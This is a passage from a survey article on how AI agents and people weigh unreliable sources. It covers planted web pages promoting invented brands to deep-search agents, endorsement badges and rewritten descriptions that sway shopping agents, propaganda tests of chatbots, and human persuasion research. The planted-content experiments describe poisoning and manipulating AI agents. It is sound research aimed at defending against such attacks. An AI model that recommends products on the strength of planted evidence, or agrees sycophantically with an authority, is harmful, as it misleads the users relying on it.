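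The study also found, as Zhu and colleagues did, that a model can recognize a bad source when checking it but still rely on it when acting as an agent. A reminder in the prompt that some websites might be unreliable had little effect. When GPT-4.1-mini worked as a separate filter, it caught 44% of the bad sites and cut harmful answers by about half. But when the same model worked as an agent, it usually passed on what those sites contained.

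### Rejecting a fake brand without recognising the fake evidence

An agent can leave out a false claim for reasons unrelated to the claim's reliability. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore measured separately whether agents recommended a made-up brand and whether they recognised what was wrong with the evidence for it.

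The agents answered 120 shopping questions using a collection of 72,039 real web pages, to which the researchers had added 770 pages promoting invented brands. The promotional pages came in three versions, with each brand and the false claim about it kept the same. The first version simply asserted the claim, typically in a personal or community post. The second worked the claim into a buying guide, ranking or review. The third added apparent corroboration, such as ratings, certificates, test reports and customer feedback.

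The agents chose which pages to open after seeing only their titles, addresses and dates. The table shows how often agents that encountered a fake brand on a planted page recommended it, even weakly. A judge model, GPT-5.5, scored recognition from 0 to 2, and the scores here are averages over all three versions.

| Model | Bare claim | Guide or review | Apparent corroboration | Recognition score |
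|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 1.09 |
| Kimi-K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 1.32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 50.0% | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 0.10 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 43.8% | 37.7% | 40.3% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.7% | 59.3% | 69.4% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 53.1% | 67.7% | 64.5% | 0.22 |
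| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 0.77 |

On average, recommendations of fake brands rose only from 43% with bare claims to 51% with apparent corroboration, and in some models they fell. The extra ratings and certificates made agents far less likely to recognize the evidence as unreliable, with recognition scores dropping from 1.02 to 0.33, but many still didn't recommend the brand. GPT-5.6 Sol scored twice as high as MiniMax-M3 on recognition but recommended fake brands about as often.

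An agent may leave out a fake brand because it found better-known products with more reviews. The user then gets a good recommendation but no warning, and the agent might recommend the fake in a category with weaker competition. The recognition score also can't credit an agent that distrusted a page without saying so, because the judge works from the visible record.

To test the effect of searching, Bi and colleagues gave Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B the same questions with the contents of a single search and no chance to look further. Both models recommended fake brands less often when they could search for themselves, even on questions where they saw planted pages in both conditions. Searching hardly improved their recognition of bad evidence. Letting the models reason before acting reduced fake-brand recommendations and improved recognition of bad evidence. For example, Qwen3.8 recommended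 fake brands in 34.2% of runs with reasoning on and 50.3% with it off.

In only about 2% of runs, an agent searched for independent information about the brand and then opened a new page that hadn't been planted. A prompt that urged caution raised this share to about 17% for all three versions of the claim. With that prompt, agents still recommended fake brands more often with apparent corroboration (38.6%) than with bare claims (28.6%).

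Bi and colleagues suggest that checking changes an agent's mind less often when the false evidence looks well supported. But the 83% of cautious runs that contained no such check could account for most of the increase. An agent took up a fake brand and then checked it in only 23 cautious runs. It dropped the brand in 17 of these, which is encouraging, but there are too few such runs to compare the three versions.

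The cautious prompt worked well for some models and hardly at all for others. Kimi-K3's rate fell to between 11% and 24%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's barely changed. With the prompt, the models processed about a quarter more text on average, and the judge rated every model's answers slightly less useful. A test that included some real but unknown brands would show whether caution improves sensitivity or mostly raises the criterion, c.

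### What a badge is worth to a shopping agent

When an agent buys something, it has to weigh an endorsement against the price and everything else on the page. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) separated these influences with a mock online shop. The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings in categories such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. An agent looked at the page and bought one item for "a typical person".

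The researchers created 500 versions of the page for each of eight categories. They shuffled the products' positions, varied their prices, ratings and review counts, and assigned three labels at random: "Overall Pick", "Sponsored" and a warning that only a few items remained. Because of the random assignment, differences in product quality can't explain the labels' effects.

They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyse choices among several options. It gives each feature a coefficient β, and adding the feature to one product changes that product's odds of being the agent's choice as follows:

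odds afterwards = odds beforehand × e^β

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" badge has a β of 1.06, so it multiplies the odds of purchase by about 2.9. If the agent would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time, the badge raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.32, which is a probability of 24%. The table applies the same calculation to the other features, starting from 10% each time.

| Change to one product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
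|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| "Only a few remaining" label | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Twice as many reviews | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| Price 10% lower | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27% | 24% | 14% |

The badge was worth far more than a 10% discount. By the same model, a seller whose product gained the badge could raise its price by 92% without losing sales when Claude was the buyer, compared with 65% for GPT-4.1 and 138% for Gemini. But the agents were less likely to choose sponsored products, and the scarcity warning, which puts pressure on the buyer without describing the product, either had no clear effect or reduced sales.

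Ratings and review counts are a form of social proof, or evidence from what other people have chosen or liked. Giving them weight is sensible if the reviews are genuine, and a shop's endorsement may also reflect information about sales or returns that the page doesn't show. In this experiment the badge carried no information because the researchers assigned it at random, but the agents had no way to know that. Unlike the customer-support agents in Basta and colleagues' study, they also had no trusted record to consult. It is therefore hard to call their response to the badge a mistake in itself, but it gives whoever controls the badge a lot of influence over what agents buy.

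The effect of position is much harder to justify, since the shop shuffled the products. For both Claude and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top increased its chance of being chosen more than the badge did, though the models favored different columns. The preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored the bottom row, but the final release favored the top. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that the order of search results made almost no difference. This may be because a research agent can use everything it reads, whereas a shopping agent has to pick one of eight similar products and may fall back on something arbitrary.

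Telling the agents to ignore position had little effect. When the prompt also told them to prioritise price, they became more sensitive to price and gave the badge less weight. Song and colleagues' agents likewise relied less on favoured sites when they had more information.

Allouah and colleagues also tested wording by asking a second AI system to rewrite a product's description so that it would appeal more to the buying agent, without inventing any features. The system was given the product's listing and its competitors' sales. The new descriptions raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying agent. About a quarter of the rewrites made a significant difference, and one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points. A better description can bring out real information that the original buried, so these gains don't all come from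 persuasive framing.

The three models are now old, and the agents never opened a product page or read a review. The simple page allows a clean comparison of the badge with price and position, but a current agent that reads several sites before buying might depend less on a single badge.

### Persuasion on one subject, work on another

In all these experiments, the doubtful content concerned the task itself. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) asked whether persuading an agent about one subject changes how it later works on another, an effect they call persuasion propagation. Their hypothetical example is an agent that accepts an argument about online privacy and then consults fewer sources when it researches diabetes treatments.

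The main experiments used a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. One group of agents first read an argument against their stated opinion on a controversial subject, and the researchers asked them to commit to the new position. A second group had a neutral conversation of the same length, and a third started the task without a conversation. The task was either to write code until it passed a set of tests or to research a topic on the web.

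| Measure (averages) | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research: time taken | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Web research: sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding: time spent | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Coding: average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Compared with the neutral conversation, the persuasive one increased research time by 56% and the number of sites by 16.3%, whereas the researchers' example describes narrower research. In coding, agents worked faster and made larger revisions after the persuasive conversation. But on all four measures, the neutral conversation moved agents further from the behaviour of those with no conversation than the persuasive one did, so the comparison doesn't show that persuasion disturbed the agents' normal behaviour.

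Two further results count against persuasion as the cause. Web activity increased whether or not the argument had changed the agent's stated opinion, and the combinations of persona and persuasive tactic that most often changed opinions did not produce reliably larger changes in later work.

A simpler experiment gives better evidence that an unrelated opinion can affect a task. Jeong and colleagues left out the persuasion and inserted a statement of belief, disbelief or neutrality just before the task. Agents with a stated belief made 3.2 searches on average, compared with 4.4 for disbelief and 4.3 for neutrality, and they opened fewer pages. The researchers don't know why. Neither experiment placed the opinion in retrieved content, so we don't know whether an opinion piece that an agent reads during one job would affect the next.

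### Chatbots and the open web

Experimenters who plant false pages choose how often an agent meets them. To roughly estimate the real frequency, Dong and colleagues examined 8,933 highly ranked search results and found that 4.3% came from content farms or similar low-quality sites. In a separate test with 1,000 health questions, giving an agent access to search changed 46 of its yes-or-no answers, many of them towards accepting risky or unproven treatments. The agent used a small model, and the researchers focused on obscure questions without settled answers, where poor sources are more common.

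Popular chatbots did fairly well in a test of real propaganda. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The researchers asked six chatbots with web access about 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked two questions about each story, a neutral one about whether the event had happened and one that assumed it had.

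The chatbots debunked the stories in about three-quarters of cases. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots corrected the false premise. ChatGPT also showed epistemic vigilance without being asked to, when it pointed out that the reported number of signatures on a petition against Taiwan's president seemed to come from Chinese state media and not from audited data.

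NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. A search failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's did not. Google objected that many of the answers marked as failures gave useful context and links.

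Some of the failures resemble those in the laboratory. Meta AI attributed a claim about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the claim, which came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded, which is consistent with bad sources misleading it.

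Because these stories were about public events, the chatbots could draw on coverage from other outlets, an advantage that agents in the planted-page experiments often lacked. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The test included only false stories, so it provides little evidence of how the chatbots would treat a surprising but true report.

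Invented things are a harder case because reliable sources have no reason to mention them. Bi and colleagues, citing the *South China Morning Post*, describe an example from China in March 2026. The team behind a television investigation into consumer protection made up a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake expert reviews, rankings and testimonials for it online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations.

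Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, describes a similar experiment, using an invented disease, in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. The disease, "bixonimania", supposedly affected the eyelids of people who spent too long in front of screens. It appeared in a few blog posts and in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. According to Smithsonian Magazine, ChatGPT might suggest it to someone who reported sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

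Osmanovic Thunström recalls that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled these out and mentioned screens and blue light. She had expected the preprints to be filtered out before they could influence a model. It isn't clear whether the chatbots had learned about the disease in training or found it through search, so the case may not be entirely about retrieved content.

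The preprints looked like medical research, but anyone who read them could tell they were fake. The university they named and its city did not exist, the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The methods section stated that the whole paper was made up. An article in a peer-reviewed journal still cited it and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made the chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. An agent that found only the journal article would have seen a respectable source, without the signs that the preprints were fake.

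## How do people judge sources, and do models make the same errors?

Long before language models existed, psychologists were attributing the same statement to different people to see how agreement changed. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave history students at Yale four short articles on current controversies. Each article had the same text for every student but carried the name of either a source that most students trusted or one that few did. For example, an article on whether anyone could yet build a practical atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had.

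The students gave their opinions in a disguised survey five days before reading, again straight afterwards, and again four weeks later. The table shows the net shift, which is the share of cases in which a student moved towards the article's view minus the share in which the student moved away.

| | Trusted source | Distrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Net shift straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
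| Change over the next four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
| Net shift after four weeks | 12.3% | 14.0% |

At first the trusted names were over three times as persuasive, but a month later the difference had gone. Students did about equally well on a quiz about the articles whichever name they had seen, so Hovland and Weiss concluded that distrust had kept them from accepting the content but not from learning it. Their explanation was that students gradually stopped connecting what they had read about submarines with *Pravda*, so their reason for rejecting the article faded faster than their memory of it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

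The main results rest on only 61 students, who each read four articles, and the effect of the source varied by subject. On the future of cinemas, a film-gossip columnist persuaded slightly more students than *Fortune* magazine. The experiment also had no neutral source, so it can't show whether trusted names added to an article's influence or distrusted ones reduced it.

By the Bayesian standard, the students were right to give more weight to Oppenheimer on atomic power. The change over the following month is harder to defend, because *Pravda* had not become more reliable. An agent can see who wrote a page while reading it, but if it saves a claim to memory without the source, as in Bronder's example of the unchecked customer note, it is in much the same position as the students were four weeks later.

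### When people read the argument instead

People rely on the source more in some situations than in others. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, proposed that readers either work through an argument or save effort with a simple rule, such as "experts are usually right" or "people generally agree with people they like". Working through the argument is more reliable but takes longer, so Chaiken expected readers to do it when they care about getting the answer right.

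In Chaiken's main experiment, students read an interview in which a university administrator first praised or insulted students, then gave two or six arguments for a proposal. Students who expected to discuss the proposal at a later session were more persuaded by six arguments than by two, and the administrator's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were more persuaded by the likable administrator, and the number of arguments made no significant difference. These results fit the theory, but the difference between the two groups in these effects wasn't statistically significant. A smaller follow-up with 80 students gave a clearer result, mainly because one argument from a likable speaker was more persuasive than five from an unlikable one when the issue hardly affected the reader.

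Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied the quality of arguments but kept their number at eight, because a reader can count arguments without thinking about any of them. Their 145 students at the University of Missouri heard a recorded report in favour of a compulsory final exam. The strong version cited evidence such as improved test scores at other universities. The weak version relied on opinions and anecdotes, including one about a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The researchers attributed the report to either a class at a local high school or a national commission chaired by a Princeton professor. They told half the students that the exam might start the next year and the other half that it might start in ten years, long after they had left.

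When the exam was ten years away, the commission persuaded students significantly more than the high school class did. When it was one year away, the difference between the sources was no longer significant and the quality of the arguments mattered more. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann's *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* found a similar pattern in magazine advertisements endorsed by sports stars or ordinary people.

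The arguments also affected how qualified students thought the author was. On an 11-point scale, they rated the author's qualifications at 7.6 after strong arguments and 4.9 after weak ones. The difference between the commission and the high school class was smaller (6.8 and 5.7). The Bayesian model of reliability predicts this pattern, since a good argument is evidence of a competent source.

Relying on the source was arguably sensible when the exam was far off, since a commission on higher education probably knows more about exams than a school class.

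### Equations, brain scans and exact figures

Technical detail can impress readers even when it contributes nothing. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 people online who said they had a postgraduate degree and experience of reading research. Each rated the quality of two real abstracts, one on food sharing among foragers and the other on the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson chose one of the abstracts at random and added a sentence presenting an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols corresponded to nothing in either abstract.

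The equation raised the rating by an average of 4.7 points out of 100. The rise was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those with degrees in other subjects, such as education. People with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, but this difference was not significant. Having read more than a hundred research reports did not reduce the effect. Mathematical training is the obvious explanation for the difference between groups, but Eriksson did not test it directly, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

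Deena Weisberg and colleagues had found something similar with neuroscience in 2008. They asked people to rate good explanations of psychological findings, which gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones, which only restated it. Half the explanations also contained an irrelevant remark about the brain. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A bad explanation said that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, and the version with the remark added that brain scans pointed to frontal lobe circuitry "known to be involved in self-knowledge". As Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) recount in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, such remarks raised ratings of bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts, who also rated good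 explanations lower when they included one.

The later evidence is mixed. Scurich and Shniderman report in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that by 2014 most attempts to repeat this result and a related one on brain images had failed. In their own experiments, people found a neuroscience study sound when its result suited their beliefs and criticised the same study when it didn't. Väth and colleagues cite a later meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild effect among laypeople. In their own online study of 430 people, the irrelevant neuroscience mostly impressed participants with less expertise. In their classroom version, with 887 biology and biochemistry students over 15 years, it made the good explanation less popular. Length doesn't seem to account for the effect, although people tend to prefer longer explanations, as *People's explanatory preferences for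 scientific phenomena* notes.

People also tend to favor sources that give exact figures. In a 2014 study by Jerez-Fernández, Angulo and Oppenheimer, people judged someone who gave an answer such as "2,611 miles" to be more confident than someone who answered "2,600 miles." InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes a second part of the study, in which 163 people guessed the prices of products with help from an audience. They preferred to keep advisers who had suggested prices like $63 over those who had suggested $60. The Association for Psychological Science, in *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, warns that charlatans could exploit this preference with false precision.

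Yet the habit has some justification. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that when people made estimates under uncertainty, the more precise estimates tended to be more accurate. Sah and colleagues (2013) note that confidence also went along with accuracy in many earlier studies, so people who followed confident advisers may have been reasoning well. Zhang and Schwarz (2013) report from their earlier work that precision no longer influenced people's judgements once they had reason to doubt the speaker's expertise or trustworthiness.

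### Emotional versions of bad arguments

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotion makes bad reasoning harder for people to spot. They took 200 short arguments, each containing one of five fallacies, and had language models write 800 emotional versions that kept the same fallacies. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. The emotional version adds an invitation to imagine the joy of watching them dart around the room. Three people read each argument, named the fallacy or chose "none", and rated how convincing it was.

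Readers classed about 91% of the original arguments as fallacious, and 86% of the emotional versions. They were also worse at naming the right fallacy in the emotional versions, where their F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each type, fell by 14.5% from 0.563. But they found the emotional versions hardly more convincing, rating them only 0.04 standard deviations higher. Most ratings in the study were the lowest possible, "not convincing at all".

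Readers who reported feeling fear or sadness did worst at naming fallacies and found the arguments more convincing than readers who felt nothing. This is only a correlation, since the researchers could not assign feelings, and readers often didn't feel the emotion the model's text was meant to evoke. Because every argument was fallacious, the study also can't separate sensitivity from response bias, a limitation it shares with Omar and colleagues' medical benchmark.

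### How gullible are people?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks experiments like these give the wrong impression. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are good at deciding whom to trust, and that propaganda and advertising mostly fail unless they fit what their audience already believes. On this view, people go wrong more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication* (2025) takes a similar position, citing research in which people tracked informants' accuracy well, a skill that appears early in childhood.

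Much of the evidence above is compatible with Mercier's view. The equation added less than five points out of a hundred, neuroscience experts were not persuaded by the neuroscience, and students paid attention to arguments when the exam might affect them. The sleeper effect fits less well, because people came to accept claims they initially had good reason to doubt.

The web also removes some of the clues that people normally use. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and read it closely, and features that are easy to fake, such as an official-looking logo or domain name, often misled them. The fact-checkers glanced at the site, then opened new tabs to find out what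 others said about the organisation behind it. They reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time.

Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. It works because a site's owner controls the site but has much less control over what others write about it. The historians were experts in judging documents, but close reading worked badly for them here because it kept their attention on material the owner controlled. Agents have the tools to read laterally, but Bi and colleagues' shopping agents seldom did so unprompted.

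### Teaching people to be more careful

Training people to judge news can change their response bias without improving their sensitivity. *Bad News* and *Go Viral!* are online games that teach players how misinformation works by having them produce some. Early studies reported that players rated fake news as less reliable afterwards. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed five of these studies using signal detection theory. Where the true and fake items were comparable, the games had not improved players' ability to tell them apart. Players had become more likely to call any item false, which is a rise in c with no rise in d′.

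Hoes and colleagues (2024) found similar side effects in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. In experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, they tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation. All three reduced belief in false information but also made true information seem less credible.

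A loss of trust in true news doesn't always cancel the benefit. Guess and colleagues (2020) showed people in the United States and India Facebook's tips for spotting false news. Belief in both mainstream and false headlines fell, but belief in false ones fell further. The gap between the two grew by 26.5% in a representative American sample and by 17.5% among highly educated Indians, while a sample from a largely rural part of northern India showed no effect. Unlike d′, however, a gap between average ratings can change when people move their threshold, even if they are no better at telling the headlines apart.

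Teaching people lateral reading is more promising than warning them, because lateral reading gives them new evidence, while a warning only tells them to doubt the evidence they have. In a 2022 study, Wineburg and colleagues tested lessons in lateral reading in an American school district. Teachers gave 271 high school students six 50-minute lessons on checking sources the way fact-checkers do. These students improved more at judging online content than 228 students in ordinary classes.

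### The same problems for people and models

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models discount what a source says when the source has something to gain. It gives models two tasks that psychologists had already used with people, which makes models and people easier to compare than if each had seen different material.

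In the simpler task, two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more there are of one colour than the other. The first player gets easy pictures and the second gets hard ones with the same answers. After guessing, the second player sees either advice from the first, which may be dishonest, or the first player's real answer, obtained by "spying". A vigilant player should trust the spied answer more.

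Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further towards the other player's number when they had spied on it than when it was given as advice. Both people and models also moved further when the players would share the reward than when they were competing for it. But people moved only 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers, while the models usually moved more than 60% of the way when they wrote out their reasoning first.

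Wu and colleagues see this as a sign that written reasoning can make models too trusting. The models may have had good reason to move further, since their first guesses were right 16% to 43% of the time, compared with 55% for people. A player who is usually wrong should give more weight to someone with an easier picture. That wouldn't explain why written reasoning increased the shift, because the reasoning did little to improve the accuracy of their first guesses.

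The other task varies who is speaking and what they stand to gain. In one scenario, someone recommends a credit card and will earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the listener signs up. The speaker is the listener's romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour or a stranger, which gives 16 combinations. Similar scenarios involve a doctor who receives payments from a drug company and an estate agent on commission. The models rated the quality of the offer from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, they rated how much each speaker cared about the listener and how much each bonus would matter to the speaker.

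To judge whether these ratings fit together, the researchers used a formula from *Rational Vigilance of Motivated Communication*. It assumes that speakers weigh the listener's outcome against their own:

joint value = λ × (listener's outcome) + (1 − λ) × (speaker's outcome)

where λ runs from 0 for a selfish speaker to 1 for one who cares only about the listener. Suppose the card would leave the listener 10 points worse off and the speaker 10 points better off. For a stranger with a λ of 0.2, the joint value is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6, so the stranger gains by recommending a bad card. For a partner with a λ of 0.9, it is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 10 = −8, so the partner would keep quiet. The listener reasons backwards from the recommendation. A stranger might have made it anyway, but a partner probably wouldn't have done so unless the card was good.

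The table shows the correlation of each model's ratings of the offers with this formula's predictions, calculated from the model's own ratings of trust and incentives, and with people's ratings. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
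| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The four large models without built-in reasoning matched people closely, and more closely than the formula did. This suggests that they had picked up some human habits that the formula leaves out. The small models matched neither people nor the formula well.

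The three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) did worse than the other large models. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the formula was 0.79 when it played the person receiving the recommendation, but −0.14 when it advised a user who had received one. This is worrying because agents usually work on someone else's behalf. The researchers limited these models to 750 tokens (roughly 550 words), which may have cut some of their reasoning short. All the models tested are now old.

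A high correlation shows that a model ranks speakers much as people do, but not that it trusts them to the same degree. A model that rated every offer 30 points higher than people did could still have a correlation of 0.94. The scenarios also make the problem easy by explicitly stating the bonus. Each model rated all 16 speakers in one conversation, so it could detect that only the speaker and the bonus had changed.

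### From scenarios to real advertisements

Wu and colleagues then used material closer to what an agent finds online. They removed the brand names from transcripts of 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, for products ranging from private internet connections to nutritional supplements. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 rated each product's quality, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers.

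The correlations with the formula almost disappeared, ranging from −0.01 to 0.19. One extra sentence in the prompt, asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives, raised them to between 0.03 and 0.31. The improvement was significant in eight of twelve combinations of model and prompt. Longer transcripts seemed to lower the correlations. With the extra sentence in place, the shortest quarter of transcripts gave clearly higher correlations than the longest quarter in ten of twelve comparisons, and in the other two both were about zero.

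The researchers conclude that models can weigh motives in short, simple exchanges but get distracted in realistic ones. The drop is large, but some of it may come from differences in the test material. The bonus in the credit card scenario ranged from nothing to $1,000, while every YouTube channel was being paid to promote something, so the incentives probably varied less, which would weaken any correlation with them. Real advertisements also describe the product, and a model that used the description in its rating would depart from a formula that considers only trust and incentives. Wu and colleagues suggest that models may also have used information about the speaker's competence.

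A low correlation also doesn't mean that the models believed the advertisements, since a model that gave every product a poor rating would score near zero too. The advertisement study lacks the human comparison that makes the credit card results informative, because Wu and colleagues measured the models against the formula rather than against viewers who had rated the same 300 segments. Viewers might also be swayed by the description, or by how much they like the presenter, as Chaiken's students were.

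### Similar answers, different reasons

Even when a model's answers match people's, it may have reached them differently. Going by its title, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) found that models can agree with people about whether someone acted well while disagreeing about why the person did it. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares motive ratings from Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models with those of people who had read the same scenarios, and its title indicates that the models reported less malice and more virtue than people did. Neither title concerns trust in sources, but a model that underestimates malice would probably give dishonest sources too much credit, and a test of overall judgements alone would miss the problem.

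Thinking harder also seems to affect people and models differently. In Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman's experiment, people with a reason to think carefully paid less attention to the source. In Wu and colleagues' guessing game, models that reasoned at length moved further towards the other player's number. But the game contained no arguments to evaluate, so the models had little else to think about. Bi and colleagues' shopping agents had pages of evidence to consider, and reasoning made them less likely to recommend a fake brand, which is closer to the human pattern.

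For most of the failures in earlier sections, the available results come only from models. Kumar and Chopra (“verified” notes), Pradhan and Goley (impossible statistics) and Zhu and colleagues (false research papers) did not test a matched group of human readers. Without that comparison, we cannot tell whether people who found the same paper about the chemistry program would have believed it less often than the agents did.

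The most similar human experiments sometimes found the opposite. Eriksson's equation had nothing to do with the abstract, yet it impressed many readers, while most of Pradhan and Goley's models gave little extra credit to technical methods that didn't fit the task. But readers with mathematical training gave the equation no credit, even though nobody had told them to look for errors, whereas Pradhan and Goley's models gave extra weight to a correlation that most of them could have recognised as too high. Eriksson's nonsense may have been easier to notice than an excessive correlation, so a fair comparison would need statisticians to read the same message threads as the models and give their own estimates.

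## Why do models follow sources they can recognise as unreliable?

Zhu and colleagues' research agents endorsed conclusions from documents that the same models had labelled misleading, and Pradhan and Goley's models gave weight to a correlation that most of them could have explained was too high. Zhang and colleagues measured this gap between recognising a problem and acting on it by asking two separate questions about the same disagreement: which source has the better record, and which of the two claims to back.

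The benchmark has 500 invented scenarios about matters such as schedules, locations and permissions. In the track-record test, one source had been right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four. Each of the 13 models got the two questions in separate conversations, so naming the better source couldn't remind it to use that information.

The table covers nine of the models and the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The second column of figures shows the swap effect described earlier, where 100 is a complete reversal of the model's choices. The last column shows how much the choices shifted when only the order of the reports in the text changed.

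| Model | Named the better source | Shift when the records were swapped | Shift when the text order changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 20.8 |
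| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B could name the better source almost as reliably as GPT-6 Sol. Yet GPT-6 Sol always followed that source, while Qwen3.8-27B's choices did not shift at all. Occasional failures to recognise the better source don't explain the difference. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both times, its swap effect was still 0.7.

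These choices had no single correct answer, because the researchers left the disputes unresolved. But if nothing else favours either claim and the records are a fair guide, the better source's claim has a probability of 7/8, or about 0.88. A model that ignores the records therefore makes no identifiable error in any one scenario, but it would be wrong more often over many real disputes. A model whose choice depends on which report comes first is harder to defend. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found a similar weakness in five models, which agreed with an authority's wrong claim up to 9.9 percentage points more often when the claim came at the end of the prompt than at the beginning.

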